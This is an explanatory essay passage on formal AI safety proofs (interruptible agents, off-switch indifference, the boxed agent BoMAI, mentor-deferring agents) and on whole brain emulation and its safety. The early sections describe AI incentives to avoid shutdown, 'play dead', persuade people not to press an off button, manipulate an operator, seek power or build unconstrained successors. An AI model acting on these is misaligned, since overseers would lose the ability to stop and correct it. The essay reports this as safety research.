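An exact definition also lets researchers prove that some agents are safe in particular ways. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong did this for agents that people sometimes interrupt. In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and brings it in. Each interruption outdoors reduces the robot's reward, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody intended this.

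Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, has this property. Q-learning values each action as if the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the value it gives to the action before. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed and needs a small change to become safely interruptible. The proofs assume that the agent keeps exploring and that interruptions leave it enough chances to do so. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a version of AIXI with extra exploration can be made safely interruptible in every computable environment without randomness.

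The theorem concerns what interruptions teach an agent, and doesn't show that an agent that understands its off switch will leave the switch alone. Armstrong's *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes methods that aim to achieve this by changing the rewards so that the agent is indifferent to some feature of the world, such as whether someone presses the switch. The indifference is supposed to last even if the agent becomes far more capable than its controllers.

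Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out a weakness in one such design, in which the agent plans as if the button did nothing. The agent has no reason to protect the button, but if it learns that people will recycle a machine that ignores the button, it may "play dead" after someone presses it. It would lose reward while playing dead, so it may try to persuade people not to press the button, or seek enough power to ignore them.

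Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove the incentive to seek outside power in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent, BoMAI, exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room, and the operator gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI maximizes only its reward for the current episode, though it can learn from earlier ones. It might manipulate the operator into giving it a high reward, but nothing that happens outside after the door opens can raise its reward for that episode.

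Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the limit, BoMAI is unambitious in this sense and earns at least as much reward as a human who helps it explore. The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include a true model of the room. It also assumes that every accurate model linking reward to the outside world uses more memory than a harmless one. Because BoMAI's prior penalises memory use, this second assumption rules out an agent that predicts its rewards correctly but wrongly believes that outside events will affect them. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reasons to expect safety before the limit, and they say that BoMAI isn't practical. The engineers who build the room also have to make sure that nothing leaks out.

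Ebtekar and Cohen's own agent works in the open but sometimes hands control to trusted mentors, who may be people or other programs. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. Once the agent is used to good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If its expected value falls to −1, a mentor takes over. With L set to 999, this happens whenever the agent sees at least a 1 in 500 chance of permanent disaster. Mentors also take over at random to show it new strategies, with a probability that falls to 1 in 10 by step 1,000 and 1 in 100 by step 1,000,000.

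Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that it will never cause an event that a short enough program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The second result holds because the universal prior always includes programs in which a new event leads to disaster, and it gives these programs more weight the simpler the event is to describe.

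However, L must double for every extra bit in the event's description. An event that takes 100 bits to describe would need an L of at least about 10³⁰, and the agent would then call a mentor at almost any hint of disaster. The proven limit on how often it calls a mentor grows in proportion to L, so at that size the limit guarantees almost nothing. The agent also avoids harmless new things, including achievements beyond its mentors, and it might build a successor without these constraints.

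### From ideal agents to trained ones

AIXI is defined by a formula that maximises reward, whereas a trained neural network has no such formula. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward in training is only a signal that changes the network's parameters. The finished system may never receive a reward, and it may pursue some other goal or no particular goal.

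Cohen replied to this objection in the interview with Hear This Idea. A system that has to work out new tasks as it goes must treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should do, such as the score in a video game or a user typing "perfect, that's great" to a chatbot. The system could learn to control those observations, whether or not anyone calls them rewards. Cohen also doubts that a system could become far better than people at earning reward without trying to.

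The reply is convincing for systems that developers train very hard on many unfamiliar tasks, but weaker for those trained less thoroughly. These can score well while pursuing some other goal, as the network that ran past the coin did. Cohen answers the usual example of such a mismatch, human evolution, by arguing that evolution is slow and can't test its designs on imagined futures, whereas a training program can. If so, better training would bring a system closer to the reward-seeking agent in the argument, but nobody has shown how close today's methods get.

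The safety proofs are harder to transfer because they hold only for agents that meet their assumptions. Developers could train a network in BoMAI's sealed room and reward it one episode at a time, and it could still learn goals that concern the world outside. The result for Q-learning is the closest to practice, since people use that method, but its proof relies on a separate value for every action in every situation. The proof doesn't apply to a large neural network, which shares its parameters between situations.

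Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing methods can be adapted to their agent, because some research suggests that neural networks succeed by approximating Solomonoff's method. But their safety proof depends on a prior that gives some weight to every short program in which something new leads to disaster, and nobody has shown that trained networks have such a prior.

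## Can a brain be copied into a computer?

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the route that copies an existing brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since then and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Researchers have now mapped the complete wiring of a fly's nervous system, but nobody has emulated even a worm's.

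### Simulation and emulation

A simulation of a brain produces the same outputs as the brain. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues take this distinction from the 2008 roadmap and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain state. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one.

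People don't use the term "brain simulator" consistently. Max Schons, who led the 2025 project, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that language models are not brain simulators, but told the Allen Institute, a research organisation, that in a sense they are. No existing model has all four things that Schons says an emulation needs: a wiring diagram, accurate activity in each neuron, some of the brain's other cells and its hormone-like signals, and wiring that changes with experience.

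### From a living brain to a running model

The process has seven steps:

1. **Record activity.** Most neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Electrodes in a living brain can pick up single spikes, but only from a few thousand cells at most. Calcium imaging, which uses proteins that glow when a neuron is active, can cover up to a million cells but is usually too slow to separate the spikes.
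2. **Preserve and slice.** After death, chemicals fix the tissue in place and a machine cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick.
3. **Image.** An electron microscope photographs each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, a polymer like the one in nappies swells the tissue until a light microscope can show them.
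4. **Trace the neurons.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and people correct these mistakes by proofreading. The result is a connectome.
5. **Infer how each synapse behaves.** The images show where a synapse is and how big it is, but very little of its chemistry. Modellers have to estimate its strength and delay, and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron.
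6. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons in very short time steps.
7. **Connect a body.** Simulated senses stimulate some neurons, others move simulated muscles, and the movement changes what the senses pick up.

The simplest common model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, works like a leaking bucket. Suppose half of the neuron's charge leaks away at each step and it fires when the charge reaches 10. With an input of 6 per step, the charge goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, so the neuron fires on the third step and starts again from zero. With an input of 4, the charge climbs towards 8 and the neuron never fires. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and calculate how ions flow through each one.

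### What the route assumes

Emulation requires no theory of intelligence, just as someone can photocopy a page without knowing the language. But a photocopier only has to reproduce the marks on the paper, and nobody knows which details of a brain an emulation would have to reproduce. The connections between neurons may be nearly enough. A faithful copy may also need the types of receptor at each synapse, the hormones in the blood, the glial cells that surround the neurons, or even the states of individual molecules. The 2008 roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, mostly because of this uncertainty.

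The data also have to be complete, and ordinary recordings may not be enough to set the model's parameters. A strong synapse onto a sluggish neuron can produce the same firing as a weak synapse onto an excitable one. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching on one neuron with light and measuring how the others respond. Slicing the brain for scanning destroys it, so they need to do this first and can't later collect any measurements they missed.

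### What has changed since 2008

The amount of data that researchers can record from living neurons at any moment has grown about a hundredfold since the roadmap. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

Mapping dead tissue has advanced further. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Its makers traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, largely because software now does most of the tracing. At that price, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron to bring the total down to a billion dollars.

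Larger brains also have larger neurons. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. According to Schons, Google's tracing program PATHFINDER, released in 2025, cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. Schons expects software to do nearly all of it within a few years.

The table gives the position at the end of 2025, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the fly map of 2026 added.

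| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several animals | About half | Crawling |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | 70–80%, about once a second | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 167,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Much of the brain, mostly without separating cells | Feeding and grooming circuits |
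| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth of the brain | Hundreds | Coarse activity, with guessed wiring |

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

The obvious objection to emulation is that researchers still can't reproduce most of the behaviour of the worm C. elegans, even though it has only about 300 neurons and they have had its wiring diagram for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals went only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, added feedback from the body to the neurons and produced a realistic zigzag crawl.

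Part of the explanation is that researchers lack data on neural activity. The worm's head swings so fast and its body bends so much that software loses track of individual neurons, and the best recordings of freely moving worms cover less than a third of them. Another part is that the wiring diagram leaves out some signals. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on the others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. This is strong evidence that the wiring diagram alone is not enough to emulate the worm accurately. Researchers can measure these other signals too, so the finding doesn't rule out emulation.

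### The fly connectomes

Flies have given better results. In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model with very few assumptions. They gave every neuron the same leaky integrate-and-fire properties and based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. They adjusted only one number, the effect of each synapse, until the model's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that controls a feeding muscle fire at a realistic rate.

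The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, such as which neurons a fly needs to start feeding. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and suggests that wiring explains a lot about simple reflexes. But the tests concentrated on feeding and grooming, which were already well understood. The model's neurons also don't fire at all until someone stimulates them, unlike those of a living fly.

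In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and others. It is the largest brain map so far, with about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands from the brain to the muscles.

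Programmers soon posted videos of the "fly brain" playing Doom, trading cryptocurrency and swinging at blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault found that most of the demos with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw and could play only the track it had trained on.

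### Mice and people

Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in about the top millimetre of a mouse's brain. Nobody has a realistic plan for recording all 70 million neurons at once. Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can take as long as they like to slice and image it. Emulating a mouse will therefore probably require predicting what neurons do from how they look and which molecules they contain. There is some evidence that this could work. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues recorded from pairs of connected neurons in mouse cortex, then imaged them, and found that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

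Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning such rules in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to large brains. The best dataset of this kind comes from one larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded over 70,000 of its neurons for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. Researchers don't yet know whether rules learned from a fish would hold in a mouse.

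The largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. It contains about 16,000 cells, 104 of which had been proofread when the map was first released. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, but guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. Each point in the scan was a cube 3 millimetres wide, which holds nearly two million neurons on average. The simulated activity had a correlation of about 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, but the team had tuned the model to match such scans. The project shows that computers can simulate that many simple neurons, but it gives almost no evidence about whether anyone can copy a particular brain, or any working brain.

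### The fly that Eon Systems "uploaded"

In early March 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company's chief executive then appeared to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which came out a few days later, describes a more modest system. The company had joined together parts that other researchers had published:

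- The brain was Shiu's model. Shiu now works for Eon, and is also a co-author of the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in the company.
- A separate model of the fly's visual system fed activity into the brain model.
- The body was NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints.

The program passed signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. For example, virtual dust on the antennae stimulated touch neurons, and the resulting activity in the brain model reached neurons that trigger grooming.

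Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affected the body. They used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. A controller that had already learned to imitate real flies moved the legs, and the brain model determined only how fast to go and when to turn. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon also calls the visual activity "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did.

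The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body controller already able to produce walking can hide almost any fault in the brain model. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the controller still turns it into a tidy step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the glowing neurons in the video came from the visual model, whose activity hardly influenced the behaviour shown beside it. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment.

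The brain model did link taste to feeding and dust to grooming, through wiring that Shiu's team had tested against real flies. But those links had worked before anyone added a body, so the video was little evidence of anything new. The virtual fly also had no hunger, no ability to learn, and none of the memories of the fly whose brain supplied the map. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it an embodied model.

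### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington led by Bing Brunton and John Tuthill posted an experiment that illustrated the critics' point. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a simulated fly body whose "brain" is the connectome of a worm, an animal with no legs. Sensors in the fly's body stimulated the worm's neurons. An artificial neural network then learned, by trial and error with rewards, to convert the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one.

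The trained network produced the walking pattern. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons produce enough varied activity for such a network to extract a walking pattern. Any source of sufficiently varied signals might give the same result.

If a virtual fly walks convincingly with a fly's wiring, a worm's wiring and perhaps random wiring, then its walking is little evidence that the wiring is right. This is a problem for one proposed standard, the embodied Turing test, which a virtual animal passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from the real animal's, whatever happens inside. The sphinx would pass a simple version of this test, but might fail a harder one with new surroundings and new tasks to learn.

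Behaviour can still be useful evidence when researchers include controls. Cowley suggests giving the same body a randomly connected brain and checking whether it does as well. Another test is to silence the same neuron in the model and in a living animal and see whether both change in the same way. The sphinx doesn't undermine Shiu's 164 predictions, because those results came from the wiring without a trained network in between.

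Researchers can also compare the activity inside the model with recordings. Small errors grow over time, so no model will match a brain spike for spike for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested accepting differences smaller than those between repeated trials in the same animal. The zebrafish recordings now allow a test of this general kind, in which models receive ten seconds of activity and predict the next thirty.

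### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn

In Shiu's model, as in most others of whole brains, the strength of each synapse never changes. Such a model can react to events and hold information while the resulting activity continues. But neuroscientists think that brains store lasting memories by changing the synapses, a process called synaptic plasticity. If a real fly smells an odour and then gets an electric shock, some of the synapses that the odour activates become weaker, and the fly later avoids the smell. In a model with fixed synapses, the odour sets off the same response no matter how many shocks have followed it.

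A human emulation of this kind might hold a short conversation, but it would not remember any of it once the activity died away. It would also not meet any definition of AGI that requires learning new skills.

A learning rule is easy to add but hard to get right. One well-known rule strengthens a synapse when the neuron before it fires a few hundredths of a second ahead of the neuron after it, and weakens the synapse when the order is reversed. The rule matches some laboratory experiments well but doesn't account for how the effect changes when neurons fire faster or in bursts. Sleep, stress and drugs also affect real synapses, through chains of molecular reactions that simple rules leave out.

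Researchers can't easily measure the full rule either. They would have to watch individual synapses throughout an intact brain for hours or days. But the methods that show every synapse in detail work only on dead tissue, so they show each brain at a single moment. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study, though they may not behave as they would in a brain.

Small mistakes in the rule could also compound. If an emulation strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% each day, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep the strength of synapses within limits, and an emulation would need accurate copies of those too.

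### Scanning a human brain

According to Schons, a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one at the same rate would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a similar figure of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years.

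Expansion microscopy could eventually be much faster. The best demonstration imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would cover 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope collects data about 56 times as fast, which would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years. Each one costs up to $250,000, so the 16,000 needed to finish in a year would cost up to about $4 billion. This estimate assumes that someone will combine the faster microscope's speed with the sharper method, because the faster microscope can't yet show enough detail to trace every neuron.

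The images would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes, before compression. People couldn't proofread them by hand. Experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, and at that rate a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

### Running it

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power for a moderately detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments and synapses adapt over a few seconds but form no lasting memories. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per second of brain time:

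- Each neuron takes about 3.5 million operations per second, so 86 billion neurons take 3 × 10¹⁷.
- Each synapse takes about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 per second, so 170 trillion synapses take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹.

The total is still about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on this kind of work. (Its much higher advertised speeds are for multiplying large matrices, which doesn't help here.) Reaching the total would therefore take about 209,000 chips.

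Most of that work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second or less. The program can wait until a spike reaches a synapse and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the previous spike, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, the computation for synapses falls by a factor of 800, and neurons account for most of what remains. The whole model then needs about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 5,000 chips.

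Memory then becomes the limit, since the chips have to store every synapse whether or not it is active. With lasting plasticity included, each synapse needs about 32 bytes, which adds up to 5.4 million gigabytes. Storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce this to 3.5 million. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the smaller model would need about 40,000 of them. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce that to about 10,000, but nobody has shown that a brain model would still behave properly without them. With newer 288-gigabyte chips, the range would be 3,500 to 12,000.

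At $2 an hour to rent each H100, emulating one person would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. The emulation also couldn't reach ten times human speed on 20,000 chips. Each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them, but that speed allows only 10 microseconds per update, including the time the chips need to exchange signals.

These figures could be far too low. The Fudan simulation used simpler neurons and still ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, because the chips spent so much time waiting for data from one another. Some researchers think a faithful model may need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, simulating the neurons alone would take around 450,000 H100s.

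### When could it happen?

Schons thinks that researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval fish's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. A mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, as late as the end of the century. The human budget also depends on prices continuing to fall, since scaling up the expected cost of a mouse connectome (a wiring diagram of the brain) gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone.

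In May 2026 the Allen Institute also put human emulation a few decades away. Its forecast draws on the same report, which one of the institute's researchers co-wrote, so it is not independent. Both forecasts concern a generic human brain. Researchers will probably have to combine data from many people, so the first emulation would not be a copy of anyone in particular.

The dates depend heavily on money and on AI. The field is tiny, and spending on the scale of the AI industry would speed it up. AI already does much of the tracing and could design better experiments, but Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and must be done in sequence. If Schons is right and deep learning or another route produces AGI within the next ten or twenty years, emulation will come second.

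Even after AGI arrived, whole brain emulation would not follow at once. An AGI could take over the proofreading and much of the programming, but neurons grown for experiments on plasticity need one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for imaging takes weeks. Builders would want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain, and someone would have to manufacture thousands of microscopes. These steps might take about six months if everything worked the first time and funding were unlimited. More than a year is likelier, partly because errors in how an emulation learns take time to show up. To find out whether an emulation still behaves like a healthy person after a year of experience, its builders would have to run it for a year, or for about ten weeks at five times human speed.

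## Would an emulated person be safer than a designed AI?

An emulation would start with a human being's goals, so its builders wouldn't have to write or train goals into it. Bostrom discussed whether this would make it safer than a designed AI, which engineers would build without copying a brain. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his discussion, lists three benefits that people claim for emulations, though Bostrom had doubts about each: they would inherit human values, their behaviour would be easier to understand, and they might change the world more slowly.

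### Inherited values

Nobody knows how to specify values such as fairness in a form a machine can use, and copying a brain would avoid this problem. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) argues that a correctly built emulation would be generally safe even without much safety research. It would be as compassionate as the original person.

An emulation would also have the person's faults. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) says inherited motives have drawbacks as well as benefits, because they may include aggression and a desire for power. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an emulation may be less moral than the original because its surroundings and abilities will be so different. For example, the original may have avoided abusing power only because they had none.

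Builders could choose carefully whom to scan. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, since more people would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends uploading several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them goes rogue. But scanning destroys the brain, which rules out most living candidates. If Schons is right that the first emulation will combine data from many people, there won't be a single original whose character anyone can vouch for.

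### Familiar behaviour

People have long experience judging other people. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, whereas nobody has a comparable science of designed AI. He also expects minor copying mistakes to be tolerable, because brains cope well with small disturbances.

Brains may be better at preserving ability than character, though. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The rules by which neurons change over hours and days seem easier to disrupt. Some antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a change to a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation that got these rules slightly wrong might therefore stay coherent while its personality gradually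 changed, and a psychiatrist who interviewed it on its first day would not detect the problem.

The tests were made for people with bodies and only one life. Nobody knows what would count as a healthy reaction to waking up as one of hundreds of copies of oneself.

### A slower arrival

Eth argues that the first emulation would be unlikely to take over the world, since seven billion people with human-level intelligence had failed to do so. A designed AI might be far more capable from the start. The brain's messy structure would also make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would have more time to stop a dangerous one.

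Expensive hardware would slow things down further. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, while processors are slower. The LessWrong post estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations.

If the hardware became cheap, the change could be very fast. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, says that under standard economic models an economy of emulations could double every few weeks or less. Doubling every four weeks would make it about 8,000 times larger in a year. Progress might also be abrupt, because an almost finished emulation may be useless, while a finished one could do any desk job and its owner could copy it the same day. Bostrom saw a drawback even in a slow transition, because it makes competition between several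 rival powers more likely.

### What changes when a person is software

Because an emulated person would be a program, the program's owner could copy the person, change the speed at which they run, save their state, restore an earlier one, edit them or delete them.

Shulman describes how an employer might use these powers. Because people work much better when fresh, the employer saves the emulation in that state, runs a new copy from it for each short job, and deletes the copy within the hour. If a programmer writes 40 lines an hour when fresh but averages 10 over a whole day, including sleep, this quadruples the output from the same hardware, but it requires copies that accept being deleted after each job.

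The same method could help establish trust. All copies of a saved state begin with the same loyalties, so examiners could put thousands of them through staged temptations and then deploy fresh copies of the state they had tested. If 1,000 copies all refuse a bribe, the next one will almost certainly refuse it too. Developers can test a language model in the same way, so this is an advantage of software in general. Examiners would still learn little about temptations they didn't think of.

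Identical copies also fail together. Suppose one guard in a hundred would give in to a certain threat. Among a hundred guards hired separately, one probably will, and the others can report it. With a hundred copies of one guard, there is a 99% chance that none will give in and a 1% chance that they all will.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Copies that accept deletion can do more work for the same money, so they could outbid emulations that care more about themselves for computing time.

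Some people may already have attitudes that would let them accept being deleted and replaced by a saved copy. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers thought or leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought or leaned towards thinking that the person dies. Someone who takes the first view might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

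A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted person, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its views could change. It could assign one copy to watch every other resident. Shulman points out that this could protect a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian state permanent. Such a state might also fight more readily. An attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90% of the attacker's own population would be a disaster to ordinary citizens, but a superorganism of copies could replace its losses.

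Superorganisms could also help rivals keep agreements. Two states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams that include copies loyal to each side, then reset the inspectors so they couldn't take military secrets home. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make it more likely that a single group with bad values takes control, but less likely that unrestrained competition destroys what people value.

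The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Firms and teams manage it much better than nations do. Copies that learn different jobs become different people, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. If their owner keeps resetting them to one version, the group loses most of that learning. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would bring most of the same benefits, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. His objection is convincing for ordinary business, where learning is valuable, but weaker for a police force, because a dictator may value loyalty more than new ideas.

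### What the market would select

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which emulations do almost all the work. People would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than its hardware cost to rent, so wages would fall to the cost of the hardware. Employers would copy only the most productive workers, so most emulations might descend from about a thousand people.

Eth notes that Hanson expects most emulations to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and that there is weak evidence they would also be more law-abiding and trustworthy. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* collects some less reassuring predictions. Selection would favour emulations that are content with little leisure and willing to make short-lived copies of themselves. They might accept authority and hierarchy more readily, and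 would have less money to give away.

The market would reward compassion only where it was good for business. Eth concedes that market pressure would probably outweigh any early preference for uploading ethical people. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does and thinks that emulations' values are very hard to predict. This scenario also depends on much cheaper hardware. At current prices, an hour of emulated work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's, according to an estimate in the LessWrong post.

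### Stolen computers and stolen people

Much of the danger of emulation depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but could destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the software, which they think would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if not.

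A thief could also steal the emulation itself. Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any existing software, because emulated workers would account for a much larger share of business costs. Hanson mentions that emulations would need legal protection against being enslaved by others. The good character of the original person would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. If a stolen engineer refused to work, the thief could restart the engineer from the same saved state and try another threat or lie, as often as necessary, and the engineer would remember none of the earlier attempts.

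### Editing and value drift

An emulation might want to edit itself, for example to think more clearly. Eth acknowledges that every change could alter its values (value drift), but expects emulations to avoid changes that would turn them into people they don't want to be. They can do this only if they can predict what a change will do. Each version would also judge the next change by its own values, which earlier changes may have shifted. If every edit kept 99% of what the original cared about, a hundred edits would keep only about 37%, and no version would have noticed much difference.

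Bostrom's point about familiar behaviour applies here too, because people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave. The LessWrong post argues that some drugs already change personality, and that making someone substantially smarter is a far larger intervention. Competition would add to the danger. Shulman expects owners under enough pressure to adopt edits that raise output, even at some risk of insanity or changed values, because those who refused would go out of business.

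Resetting an emulation to the same saved state every evening prevents its values from drifting, but also erases what it learned that day. An owner who wants a worker that learns over the years has to accept that its values may change, as people's do.

### Emulations that are good enough to sell

A company could make money from an emulation that isn't a faithful copy of the original person. Bostrom noted that preserving a person's values might require a more accurate emulation than producing a useful worker would. Customers would quickly notice if an emulated accountant made arithmetic mistakes, but they might take years to notice that it no longer minded cheating people.

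*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another post on LessWrong, explains how this could happen. Researchers who can't measure some part of the brain may fill the gap with machine learning and train the whole system until it performs well. Training a system to be useful is much easier than training it to resemble a particular human. The result might behave just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverge as its artificial learning rules took effect. In the comments, the author predicts that the errors would be systematic. An emulation might, for instance, not dread things it should.

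Eth draws the relation between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. On this curve, a designed AI is moderately safe, one loosely based on the brain is less safe because it is messy but lacks human compassion, and a faithful emulation is the safest. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data. If the curve is roughly right, a faulty emulation could be more dangerous than a designed AI, and its human face and voice would make people trust it more.

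### Trusting a person and reading a goal

People trust a colleague because of how she has behaved over the years, and they don't need to know how her brain works. They could trust an emulated person for the same reason, provided the copy is accurate and someone knew the original.

Builders who copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know how to set or check the copy's goals. They could read the strength of every synapse and still not know which ones make the emulated person keep her promises. The first LessWrong post argues that researchers can already see much more of what goes on inside language models. That advantage comes mostly from the work researchers have put into interpreting and testing those models, since the numbers in an emulation would be just as accessible.

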